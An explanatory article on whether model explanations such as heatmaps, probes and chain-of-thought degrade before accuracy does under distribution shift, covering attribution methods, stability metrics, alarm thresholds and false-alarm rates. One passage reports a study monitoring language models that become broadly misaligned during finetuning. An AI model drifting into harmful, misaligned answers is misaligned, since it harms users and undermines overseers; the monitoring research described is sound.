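# Do Explanations Degrade Before Behaviour Does Under Distribution Shift?

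## What does it mean for an explanation to degrade before behaviour?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model learned from and the data it now receives. It usually makes the model less accurate. It may also degrade the explanations people attach to the model's outputs, such as a heatmap of the parts of a photo that mattered for its label. Explanations could serve as an early warning if they tend to go wrong before the model's answers do, but not if they go wrong afterwards or at unrelated times.

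The order matters because computing accuracy requires the right answers, which tend to arrive late or never once a model is in use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a lender, which learns about repayment only from the people it lent to. Computing an explanation, however, requires only the model and the input.

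Wildlife cameras make a convenient running example. Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that heat or motion sets off, and an image classifier then names the animals in the photos. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, trained a standard image network to tell 182 species apart and tested it on cameras it had never seen. In the version of the data that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, the 129,809 training photos came from 243 cameras and the unfamiliar photos from 48 others. Koh and colleagues scored the network by macro F1, which balances missed animals against wrong identifications and gives a rare species the same weight as a common one. It scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photos from familiar cameras and 31.0 on unfamiliar cameras. (A current network may do better on both.)

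Suppose someone keeps a heatmap for every photo. In photos from the old cameras, the bright patch sat on the animal's flank, but in photos from a new camera it spreads into the grass. Whether this is a warning depends on what kind of shift the new camera introduced, what the heatmap measures, and what counts as a worse explanation.

### Kinds of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors as P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by the part that changes:

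- **Covariate shift**: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. The new camera takes darker photos from a lower angle, but a photo of a badger is still a photo of a badger. The standard case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night.
- **Label shift**: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. The new camera stands by a river and sees more otters, each of which looks the way otters always did.
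- **Concept shift**: P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Zoologists split one species into two, and half the old labels become wrong overnight. The thesis on model monitoring uses the price of a city-centre flat before and after COVID-19: same flat, different price.

Real shifts mix these. A new camera changes the light and the background, and also how often each species walks past.

Under concept shift, the right answers can change even when the photos do not. If the photos and the model stay the same, every heatmap stays the same too, so the heatmaps cannot reveal the change. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) proposes monitoring explanations to detect changes in how a model handles its data, and states that its method cannot detect concept shift.

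Shifts also differ in how they arrive. In graded corruption, an experimenter damages test inputs by known amounts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kanamugire and Djoumessi, 2026) did this to microscope images of blood cells, using six levels each of two kinds of noise and of blur, and tested four malaria classifiers at every level. A jump to a new domain, like the new camera, has no intermediate levels, so one can compare how much explanations and behaviour degrade, but not directly which degraded first. Gradual drift unfolds over time. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) fed a classifier a stream of 130 time steps in which the data changed between steps 55 and 115. An early signal gives people time to act only in this last setting. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues point out that a model can withstand artificial image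 corruption and still fail when it moves to another dataset.

### Attributions, probes and written reasoning

Three kinds of explanation come up throughout the research on this question.

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The heatmap is one, with pixels as the parts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used method, Integrated Gradients. It needs a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. For a network F and a photo x, the score of pixel i is

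$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

To score pixel i, the method fades the photo in from black, measures at every stage how much the output would respond to a small change in that pixel, averages those responses, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The scores for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the network's output for "badger" is 0.02 on the black image and 0.92 on the photo, the pixel scores sum to 0.90.

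The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, splits the credit differently. It treats the features as players who join a team one at a time, and it credits each with the change in output on joining, averaged over all possible orders. With p features in a set N, and v(T) for the expected output when one fixes the features in T and averages over the rest, feature j receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(T\cup\{j\}) - v(T)\big).$$

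Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even without distribution shift. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and an actual input of x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half, because the minimum rises only when the second input is added, and each input comes second in half of the orderings. The paper calls a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". It also argues that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples, and it offers four repaired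 sets of axioms. A finding that "the attributions drifted" therefore always depends on both the model and the attribution method.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. The simplest probe calculates σ(w·h + b), where h is the vector of activations, w and b are fitted on labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. For example, one could fit a probe on the animal classifier's activations to predict whether a photo contains any animal. Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy, but an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. A probe also depends on its own training data, so photos from a new camera can make the probe fail while the network still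 works.

Chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a model that accepts images might note a striped face and short legs and then answer "badger". The quality of this reasoning depends on whether the steps are true, whether the answer follows from them, and whether they had anything to do with how the model reached the answer. Unlike a heatmap, which is computed after the label and has no effect on it, written reasoning can influence the answer, so it is part of the model's behaviour as well as an account of it.

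### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

For all three, "quality" can mean stability, faithfulness or plausibility. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or harmlessly. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people.

Plausibility is the easiest to mistake for the others. One common test of heatmaps measures how much of the score falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photo of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf under the insect. That counts as an error under the box test, but the network may be using the leaf. A heatmap that looks plausible but is unreliable is more worrying. Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that a clinician who sees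 a correct diagnosis and a tidy heatmap cannot tell that noise in the image has made the heatmap unreliable.

An explanation can also become less faithful while staying stable. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) followed a fraud detector across four periods of card transactions. The ranking of features by importance stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. To test faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five features the explanation ranked highest with their typical training values and measured how far the detector's score moved. The score should move a lot if the explanation has picked the right features, and it moved far more than when Ozechi replaced features at random. But the effect shrank by 9.1 percent from the first period to the last.

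That 9.1 percent may not all be lost faithfulness. Over the same periods, the detector's importance scores spread out, from the equivalent of 206 features to 222. When a decision rests on more features, replacing any five of them moves the detector's score less, even if the explanation has named the right five. Sundararajan and colleagues identified another weakness of such tests in image models. Altering an image's important pixels makes it look unnatural, so the test introduces a distribution shift of its own, and the score may drop only because the image is unlike those the network was trained on.

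### Changed is not the same as worse

Most monitoring methods measure explanation drift, which is a change in explanations between reference data and later data. Explanations can drift without degrading. Suppose the animal classifier can recognise badgers by their facial stripes or by their low, wide outline, and relies on the stripes in daytime images. The new camera shoots at night, when the stripes wash out, so the classifier uses the outline instead and still outputs "badger". A faithful heatmap must then shift from the stripes to the outline, because a heatmap that stayed on the stripes would no longer show what the classifier used.

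Mougan and colleagues give a simple example in which a model adds two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The right answer is still the sum, so the model loses no accuracy, and the distribution of its outputs does not change. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Measured from the training averages, the first number's mean attribution rises from 0 to +1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. The attributions shift a lot even though each one is correct.

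An explanation can also become false without changing. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem about explanations that are simplified stand-ins for a model. A stand-in can match the model closely on the training data but be wrong about some rare kind of input. A modest shift towards that kind of input exposes the error, while the model itself still performs well. The theorem uses the most damaging shift, so it proves that this can happen but not how often it does.

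In the strict sense, an explanation therefore degrades when it becomes less faithful. Much of the evidence is about drift, which is easier to measure and sometimes coincides with a loss of faithfulness.

### What counts as behaviour

Behaviour means performance on the task, measured by accuracy or a similar metric such as F1. A lower score on new data shows that the shift hurt performance only if the new data are not simply harder. Koh and colleagues think the wildlife photos in the test set are unlikely to be harder, because they randomly assigned many cameras to the training and test sets.

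Confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, is separate from behaviour. A classifier whose confidence in "infected" over "healthy" drops from 0.94 to 0.55 is still right if the cell is infected. In the malaria study, one network kept 100 percent accuracy through three levels of speckled noise while its average confidence fell to about 94 percent. (Accuracy started at 100 percent because Kanamugire and Djoumessi sampled only images that the network classified correctly to begin with.) Confidence is therefore another possible warning signal to compare with explanations. A study that counted falling confidence as failing behaviour would date the failure too early, which would make explanations seem slower to degrade by comparison.

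### Four possible outcomes

If we plot one curve for explanations and one for behaviour, the explanation curve can move first, the behaviour curve can fall first, both can move together, or the two can be unrelated. Szandala and Raczkowski found all four patterns in a single set of simulations. Their classifier sorted graphs (networks of nodes and links) and could recognise a positive graph by either of two dense clusters, A or B. The explanation was an importance score for each link, and an alarm went off when the kinds of link that used to matter lost importance. They measured behaviour by coverage, which is how often the classifier's set of possible labels contains the right one. The target was 90 percent. They ran each kind of shift 30 times.

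| Outcome | With the wildlife camera | In the simulations of Szandala and Raczkowski |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | The heatmap leaves the animal weeks before errors rise | The nodes of cluster A disappear gradually; the alarm comes a median 13 steps before coverage fails |
| Both together | The lens cracks, and heatmap and labels fail the same day | Both clusters collapse at once; the alarm comes a median 1 step after coverage fails |
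| Behaviour first | Errors rise while the heatmap still sits on the animal, and it moves later | Links inside A reattach to other nodes; the alarm comes a median 14 steps late |
| No relation | Errors rise and the heatmap never moves, or it moves and no errors follow | Background links multiply; coverage fails in all 30 runs without one alarm |

The behaviour-first row depends heavily on how one summarises the explanation. After seeing that failure, Szandala and Raczkowski added a second alarm, which responds when importance moves from one kind of link to another even if the total stays level. With both alarms running, the same shift produced a median lead of 8.5 steps between the alarm and the measured drop in behaviour. Adding the second alarm lowered specificity. The original alarm had not fired in any of 30 runs of a harmless change, while the pair gave one false alarm in ten fresh runs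 of it.

The length of the lead also depends on measuring it against coverage. Coverage tends to fail before accuracy because confidence erodes before the top answer changes, so leads measured against accuracy would probably be longer. Leads vary a good deal between runs, which a median doesn't show. When cluster A thinned out in place, the original alarm led by a median of 9 steps but gave no lead in three runs out of ten.

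## How can one tell which fell first?

Suppose the animal classifier's accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, while the similarity of its heatmaps to last season's falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The heatmaps have not necessarily degraded twice as much, because accuracy and similarity are on different scales. A change of 0.10 may be normal variation in one and a collapse in the other. We can tell which fell first only after identifying each measure's onset, the moment it leaves the range it stayed within on familiar data.

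### Onset and lead

To find an onset, one records a signal on unshifted data, measures how much it varies there, and sets a threshold that ordinary variation rarely crosses. The onset t is the first crossing after that. The lead is then

$$L = t_{\text{behaviour}} - t_{\text{signal}},$$

which is positive if the signal crosses its threshold first.

The choice of threshold can determine which measure appears to fall first. In an invented example, weekly accuracy on familiar data averages 90 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and heatmap similarity averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

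| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 80 | 76 | 73 |
| Heatmap similarity | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

With both thresholds two standard deviations below average (86 percent for accuracy and 0.72 for the heatmaps), the heatmaps fall below theirs in week 3 and accuracy in week 5. With both at four standard deviations (82 percent and 0.64), the order reverses, and accuracy falls below its threshold in week 6 and the heatmaps in week 8. The heatmaps slipped early and then levelled off, while accuracy held and then dropped steeply, so the two curves cross when plotted in standard deviations.

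Either threshold is defensible, but they differ in how often they raise false alarms. If the weekly similarity follows a bell curve, it falls two standard deviations below average about once in 44 ordinary weeks, so the monitor would raise roughly one false alarm a year. At four standard deviations, it would raise one in about 600 years. A lead is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

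Using the same threshold for every signal doesn't solve this, even after standardising them. Szandala and Raczkowski, whose graph simulations supplied the four outcomes above, ran all their signals through one detector, the Page–Hinkley test. It adds up how far a signal exceeds its usual level plus a tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, so a small but persistent change eventually triggers it. At the shared default threshold, a rival alarm based only on each node's number of links went off in 87 percent of the harmless runs, while the original explanation alarm went off in none. To compare the two fairly, they then gave each signal the lowest threshold at which it raised no alarm on those runs. They also tried three other detectors in one of their simulations. The median lead ranged from 23 to 28.5 steps, and the lead was positive in all ten runs with every detector,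 so the choice of detector in that simulation affected the length of the lead but not its sign.

The behaviour curve needs the same care. Coverage, their measure of behaviour, can be oversensitive if the model is almost always certain on familiar data, because the set of possible labels is then so small that a harmless change excludes the right one. In early trials, this left coverage as much as 53 points below its target. Overall coverage can also give no sign that a serious failure has begun. On a network of real Bitcoin transactions, about nine in ten of them lawful, it rose from 90.1 to 93.2 percent after a darknet market shut down, while coverage of the illicit transactions fell from 68.1 to 8.3 percent.

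### Comparing explanations only where the answer is unchanged

Explanation similarity is hard to interpret when the prediction changes, because an attribution explains one particular output. If the classifier labels a photo "badger" and a noisier copy "fox", the first heatmap explains the badger score and the second explains the fox score. The heatmaps should differ, so the difference doesn't show that the explanation method is fragile.

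Prediction-invariance filtering removes such cases. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark around it. For a classifier f, a set of images D and an alteration τ, such as added noise, the filter keeps

$$D_\tau = \{(x, \tau(x)) : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x)),\ x \in D\},$$

the pairs in which the top label is the same before and after. The share of pairs that survive, |D_τ|/|D|, is the retention rate. The benchmark covers about 70,000 images from three collections (ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10), four image networks and five alterations: a rotation of 15 degrees, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 1.5-fold increase in brightness, random noise, and heavy JPEG compression. It tests four attribution methods. Integrated Gradients is one, and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, is another. Grad-CAM draws a coarse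 heatmap from a late layer of the network, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.

For each surviving pair, the benchmark compares the two attribution maps A₁ and A₂ in three ways. Structural similarity compares them patch by patch:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}.$$

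Here μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance and σ₁₂ the covariance of the two patches, while c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor is high if the patches are equally bright, and the second if they have the same pattern. Spearman correlation ignores brightness and compares only the ordering of the pixels by importance. With r₁ⱼ and r₂ⱼ for the ranks of pixel value j in the two maps,

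$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (r_{1j} - \bar r_1)(r_{2j} - \bar r_2)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_{1j} - \bar r_1)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (r_{2j} - \bar r_2)^2}}.$$

Top-k Jaccard overlap looks only at the k most important values, 100 out of 150,528 in this benchmark:

$$J_k = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(A_2)|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(A_1) \cup \mathrm{top}_k(A_2)|}.$$

If two maps share 50 of their top 100 values, J is 50/150, or 0.33.

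Even these three measures have no common scale. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar average them into one score, after converting ρ to (ρ + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Two unrelated orderings then score 0.5, while two unrelated top-100 lists have a Jaccard score of almost 0. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, they report 0.71 for structural similarity, 0.60 for Spearman and 0.06 for Jaccard, and they call the first two moderate. But the composite scores match these components only if 0.60 is the converted figure, which makes the actual rank correlation about 0.21. The Jaccard figure means the maps shared about 11 of their top 100 values. A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative explanation would score, so some studies include random attributions as a baseline.

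### How many pairs survive the filter

The paper's main finding is that, averaged over networks and collections, only 34.5 percent of pairs survive under noise and 0.1 percent under the 20-pixel shift. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* supplement gives a rate for each network, and the table compares averages of those rates with the published figures.

| Alteration | ImageNet | COCO | CIFAR-10 | Average in the main paper |
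|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71% | 76% | 20% | 34.5% |
| Rotation | 55% | 58% | 35% | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Brightness | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Sideways shift | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The supplement's noise rates average about 56 percent, well above the published 34.5 percent. The paper's comparison between datasets has a similar problem. It reports 63.3 percent retention for ImageNet and 11.5 percent for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet figure matches an average over rotation and noise alone, while the CIFAR-10 figure covers all five alterations. On those two, CIFAR-10 retains about 27 percent.

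That is still low, partly because of the setup. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar enlarged CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images sevenfold and kept the networks' original output layer, which chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although CIFAR-10 has ten. Slight noise can then change the predicted breed of a blurry dog, and the filter discards the pair even though both breeds would count as "dog" in CIFAR-10. The researchers argue that the mismatch doesn't matter because both images in a pair go through the same output layer. That is a fair defence of the similarity scores, but not of the retention rates, which depend directly on how many close alternatives the network can choose from.

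The 0.1 percent agreement under a sideways shift is harder to believe, because two labels drawn at random from 1,000 classes would agree about that often. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), versions of ResNet-50, one of the benchmark's networks, gave two copies of an ImageNet photo the same label 86 to 89 percent of the time after diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) tested the same type of network on short clips in which noise, brightness, rotation and other properties varied slightly from frame to frame. The label changed between neighbouring frames only 7.9 percent of the time, though those steps were smaller than the benchmark's. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suspect that the black strip their shift leaves at the edge of the image is the cause, but it covers only a tenth of the width. Their numbers also conflict,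 because they put the smallest surviving set at 553 pairs, yet 0.1 percent of their 40,000 ImageNet photos is 40. A fault in the image processing seems at least as likely as extreme sensitivity to shifts, so the rate is a poor guide to what the filter would remove elsewhere.

In text, excluding cases where the label changed can make almost no difference to measured instability. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how unstable attributions were across 64,800 cases, then again using only the cases with an unchanged label. The instability score fell from 0.475 to 0.471 for BERT, an older language model, and from 0.147 to 0.125 for the newer Qwen 7B, a drop of about 15 percent. Most of the instability in both models therefore did not come from changed labels.

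### What an unchanged label leaves open

The idea of the filter predates the benchmark. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe a stability measure from 2018 that already requires the predicted class to stay the same, and they argue that this requirement is too weak. They trained a small network on a toy problem and changed its inputs slightly. The inputs all kept their label, but for some of them the network's internal activations resembled those of the opposite class. A faithful explanation should change in such cases, as with the badger's stripes and outline. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the activations, so that an explanation is penalised only for changing more than the model did.

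Confidence can also change while the predicted label stays the same. If it falls from 0.94 to 0.55, the Integrated Gradients scores have to change too, because their total falls with it. The change in the heatmap would then add nothing to what the confidence score already showed. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), on detecting attacks on networks of connected devices, uses a stricter filter that requires both the same class and a similar confidence. It took 100 traffic records, half of them attacks, slightly altered nine continuous measurements such as the packet rate, and kept at most five acceptable variants of each record. Explanation drift that remains after this filter carries information that the confidence score does not, so the stricter filter better tests whether explanations add anything as a warning.

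A label that stays the same can also be wrong. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attached a new 80-class output layer but did not fine-tune the model on COCO, so a surviving pair there may be the same mistake made twice. Studies that ask whether explanations drift while behaviour is still good also need to check accuracy.

The discarded pairs can also help show whether an explanation method responds to changes in the label. A method that returned the same heatmap for every input would look perfectly stable but be uninformative. In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) therefore multiply consistency by responsiveness. Consistency is how similar the heatmaps are when the label stays the same. Responsiveness is how well heatmap similarity separates pairs with a changed label from those without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.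 The two numbers are more informative separately, because a method whose heatmap never changed would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 on the product, higher than the best score in the main comparison, 0.481.

The filter helps with the question of order mainly by isolating the interval in which an early warning could occur. If we add noise to a badger photo in small steps, the label flips at some step. The heatmap gives an early warning for that photo only if it changes noticeably before then. Measuring this requires many levels of noise, but the benchmark applies each alteration at a single strength. It therefore shows that explanations can change while the label stays the same, but not how long before the label they change.

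Averaging over many photos can also hide deterioration in individual explanations. Predictions flip first on the hardest photos, which then drop out, so the average at high noise covers only the easy ones and can stay level. Following the same photos across noise levels avoids this. The filter also requires each photo both with and without the shift, which limits it to controlled experiments, since a photo from a new camera has no unshifted version.

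### Detecting a change and warning of failure

Even a well-calibrated alarm may only show that something changed, and many changes are harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes raising an alarm only when accuracy or another chosen measure of performance has dropped. Its tests limit the false-alarm rate even if someone checks the monitor continuously, but they require correct labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces the true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to compensate for imperfect estimates. Both methods aim to detect harm soon after it begins, and an alarm at that point still has a negative lead.

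*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), which tests language models in long conversations, sets a stricter standard for warnings. An alarm before a scheduled change is a false alarm, and an alarm within 33 turns after it is a detection. A signal counts as an early warning only if it also sounds before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, keeps false alarms on stable conversations at the agreed rate, and does both for more than one model. Without the limit on false alarms, a monitor that sounded constantly would have the longest lead. Requiring more than one model guards against a lead that is specific to one model.

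Control experiments can help identify false leads. Szandala and Raczkowski included a harmless change to catch monitors that react to anything new. They also tested a sudden collapse that left no time for a real warning. If the explanation alarm had gone off first there, it would have shown only that this alarm was faster than the coverage alarm. The original explanation alarm passed both tests. The coverage measure did worse on the harmless change, where it fluctuated in 7 of 30 runs.

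A good detector can still give no early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked language models during additional training that can make them broadly harmful. Its monitor predicts the rate of misaligned answers, so the same 6 percent threshold can be applied to the predicted and measured rates. Both rates crossed it in 24 runs. The predicted rate crossed first in four of these runs, at the same time as the measured rate in 16, and later in four. Its mean lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

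In the same study, the monitor raised five alarms at points where the measured rate was still below 6 percent, and in every case the run later crossed the threshold. All five are false alarms if scored point by point, but early warnings if scored by run. Researchers have to decide beforehand how long before a failure an alarm can come and still count. Otherwise, any alarm before an eventual failure counts as a success.

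Calibration takes time. Şenol's main monitor averages the last 20 turns and then ignores the first 20 averages while it establishes a baseline, so it cannot raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A later version used individual turns and a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. In simulations of a 0.3 drop at turn 31, the later version detected the drop within two turns in 45 percent of cases, while the original never detected it that quickly.

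### The smallest drop that accuracy can reveal

A lead also depends on how soon a failure can appear in the accuracy curve. Suppose a monitor averages over the last W answers from each of m streams, such as cameras or conversations, for a total of n = mW answers, each either right or wrong. An answer is right with probability p₀ before the shift and p₁ = p₀ − δ after it. If the answers are independent, the average has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before the shift and σ₁/√n after it, where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), and for large n it is roughly normally distributed.

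Write z_q for the point on the standard bell curve with a share q of the area below it. To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the threshold k must lie at

$$k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

To catch the drop with probability β or more, the threshold must also lie far enough above the new average:

$$k \ge p_1 + z_{\beta}\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Putting the first expression into the second and rearranging gives the smallest drop that such a monitor can reliably detect, the bound that Şenol proves:

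$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_{\beta}\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

If the usual accuracy is 0.8, the window is 20, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent and the chance of detection is 80 percent, then σ₀ is 0.4 and z₀.₉₅ is 1.645. For one stream, the threshold is therefore 0.147 below the usual accuracy, at about 0.65. A drop of 0.24 takes accuracy to 0.56, where σ₁ is 0.496. Since z₀.₈ is 0.842, the right-hand side is (0.658 + 0.418)/4.47, or 0.24, which matches the drop.

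| Streams pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one look | Same, with 67 looks | Drop detected in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The first column assumes the monitor checks the data only once. A monitor that checks at every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the next column divides the 5 percent over the 67 turns from 34 to 100. The last column comes from Şenol's simulations of monitors that had 33 turns to find a drop and learned their thresholds from only 12 stable streams. The scheduled shifts in the actual experiment lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3, so a single conversation was too short to reveal most of them.

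The formula somewhat understates the smallest detectable drop when windows are small. With 20 answers and a true accuracy of 0.8, 13 or fewer are right 8.7 percent of the time, above the intended 5 percent. Staying below 5 percent requires a threshold of 12 or fewer, which raises the smallest detectable drop to about 0.27. The drop must be larger still if the answers are dependent. For example, if one badger lingers in front of the camera and sets it off ten times, those ten photos hold much less information than photos of ten different badgers. Pooling cameras helps only if the shift reaches them at about the same time.

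This affects the lead because a heatmap similarity score usually varies less from photo to photo than a series of right and wrong answers does. If the heatmap score has a standard deviation of 0.1 per photo, against 0.4 for accuracy, then over a window of 20 its threshold can lie 0.037 below normal, compared with 0.147 for accuracy. If both averages start to fall at the same moment, by 0.01 per turn, the heatmap alarm sounds around turn 4 and the accuracy alarm around turn 15. The heatmap then leads by 11 turns, though the explanations did not degrade any earlier. A sudden collapse is a weak control for this because both signals cross their thresholds at once. A slow shift known to damage both together would be better.

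The extra 11 turns of warning are still useful in practice. They show that the signal is more precise, but they are not evidence that explanations break down before behaviour.

### How many quiet controls are enough?

A claim of few false alarms usually rests on control streams in which nothing harmful happened. If the true false-alarm rate per stream is r, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent streams is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the highest rate that n quiet streams leave plausible at 95 percent confidence:

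$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Two control streams without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78 percent, and twelve with a rate of up to 22 percent. Szandala and Raczkowski's original alarm raised no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5 percent. Their pair of alarms raised one false alarm in ten fresh runs, so its true rate could be as high as 39 percent. Runs used to choose the threshold don't count towards the sample size n, because a threshold chosen to raise no alarms on them will raise none. Showing a rate below 5 percent takes 59 fresh control streams without an alarm.

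## Why might an explanation change while the answer stays right?

A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so its answer stays the same as long as that label stays highest, however far the scores move. A photo can therefore change a good deal before the answer does. Most attributions have no such threshold, so they change along with the photo.

Take again the badger's two cues, facial stripes (a) and a low, wide outline (b), and let each run from 0 for absent to 1 for clear. The classifier outputs "badger" when the score

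$$z = 4a + 4b - 2$$

exceeds 0, and its confidence is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Compared with a photo that has neither cue, both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values credit the stripes with 4a and the outline with 4b. Now let dusk wash out the stripes and leave the outline clear.

| Stripes (a) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (z) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Stripes' share of the attribution | 50% | 43% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
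| Confidence | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.88 |

The stripes' share of the attribution falls to zero while the answer stays right. The answer becomes wrong only if the outline then fades below 0.5. An alarm triggered by the drop in the stripes' share could therefore sound well before the first error, but it would be a false alarm if the outline never faded that far.

Confidence also falls, from 0.998 to 0.88. It must fall in this example because the attributions add up to the change in the score, and the outline's contribution stays at 4 while the stripes' contribution disappears. A classifier that needs only one of the two cues can behave differently. If the score is z = 8 max(a, b) − 2, it stays at 6 for as long as the outline is clear, and confidence stays at 0.998. The stripes' share of the Shapley attribution is a/2, since they raise the score by 8a if they are added before the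 outline and by nothing if they are added after it. That share still falls from 50 percent to 0 as the stripes disappear, so the shift is visible in the explanation but not in the confidence score.

Slack can also run out while the monitored attributions stay the same. Suppose glare (c) counts heavily against "badger", so that z = 4a + 4b − 8c − 2. With both cues clear, the answer flips once c passes 0.75, but the stripes and the outline share their credit evenly throughout. A monitor that tracked only those two cues would miss the failure, while one that included glare would show its contribution falling from 0 to −6 by then.

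### Curvature makes gradients move faster than outputs

In the two-cue example, the plain gradient of the score is 4 for each cue whatever the photo looks like, so an explanation made of gradients alone would never change. In deep networks it does, sometimes much faster than the output. For a score S and a small change δ to the input x,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the score curves. A linear score has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

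In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photos too slightly for people to notice, and the heatmaps changed drastically while the labels stayed the same. Deliberate attacks changed the heatmaps most, but random noise also changed them considerably. Across 512 correctly classified ImageNet photos, randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels left less than 30 percent overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after.

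Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, are an extreme case. Their score consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the crease, so even the rule that attributions change smoothly has exceptions. For example, the score 8 max(a, b) − 2 has a crease where the stripes (a) and the outline (b) are equal. With the outline at 0.99, the gradient attributes the score only to the stripes when a is 1.00 and only to the outline when a is 0.98, although the score falls by just 0.08.

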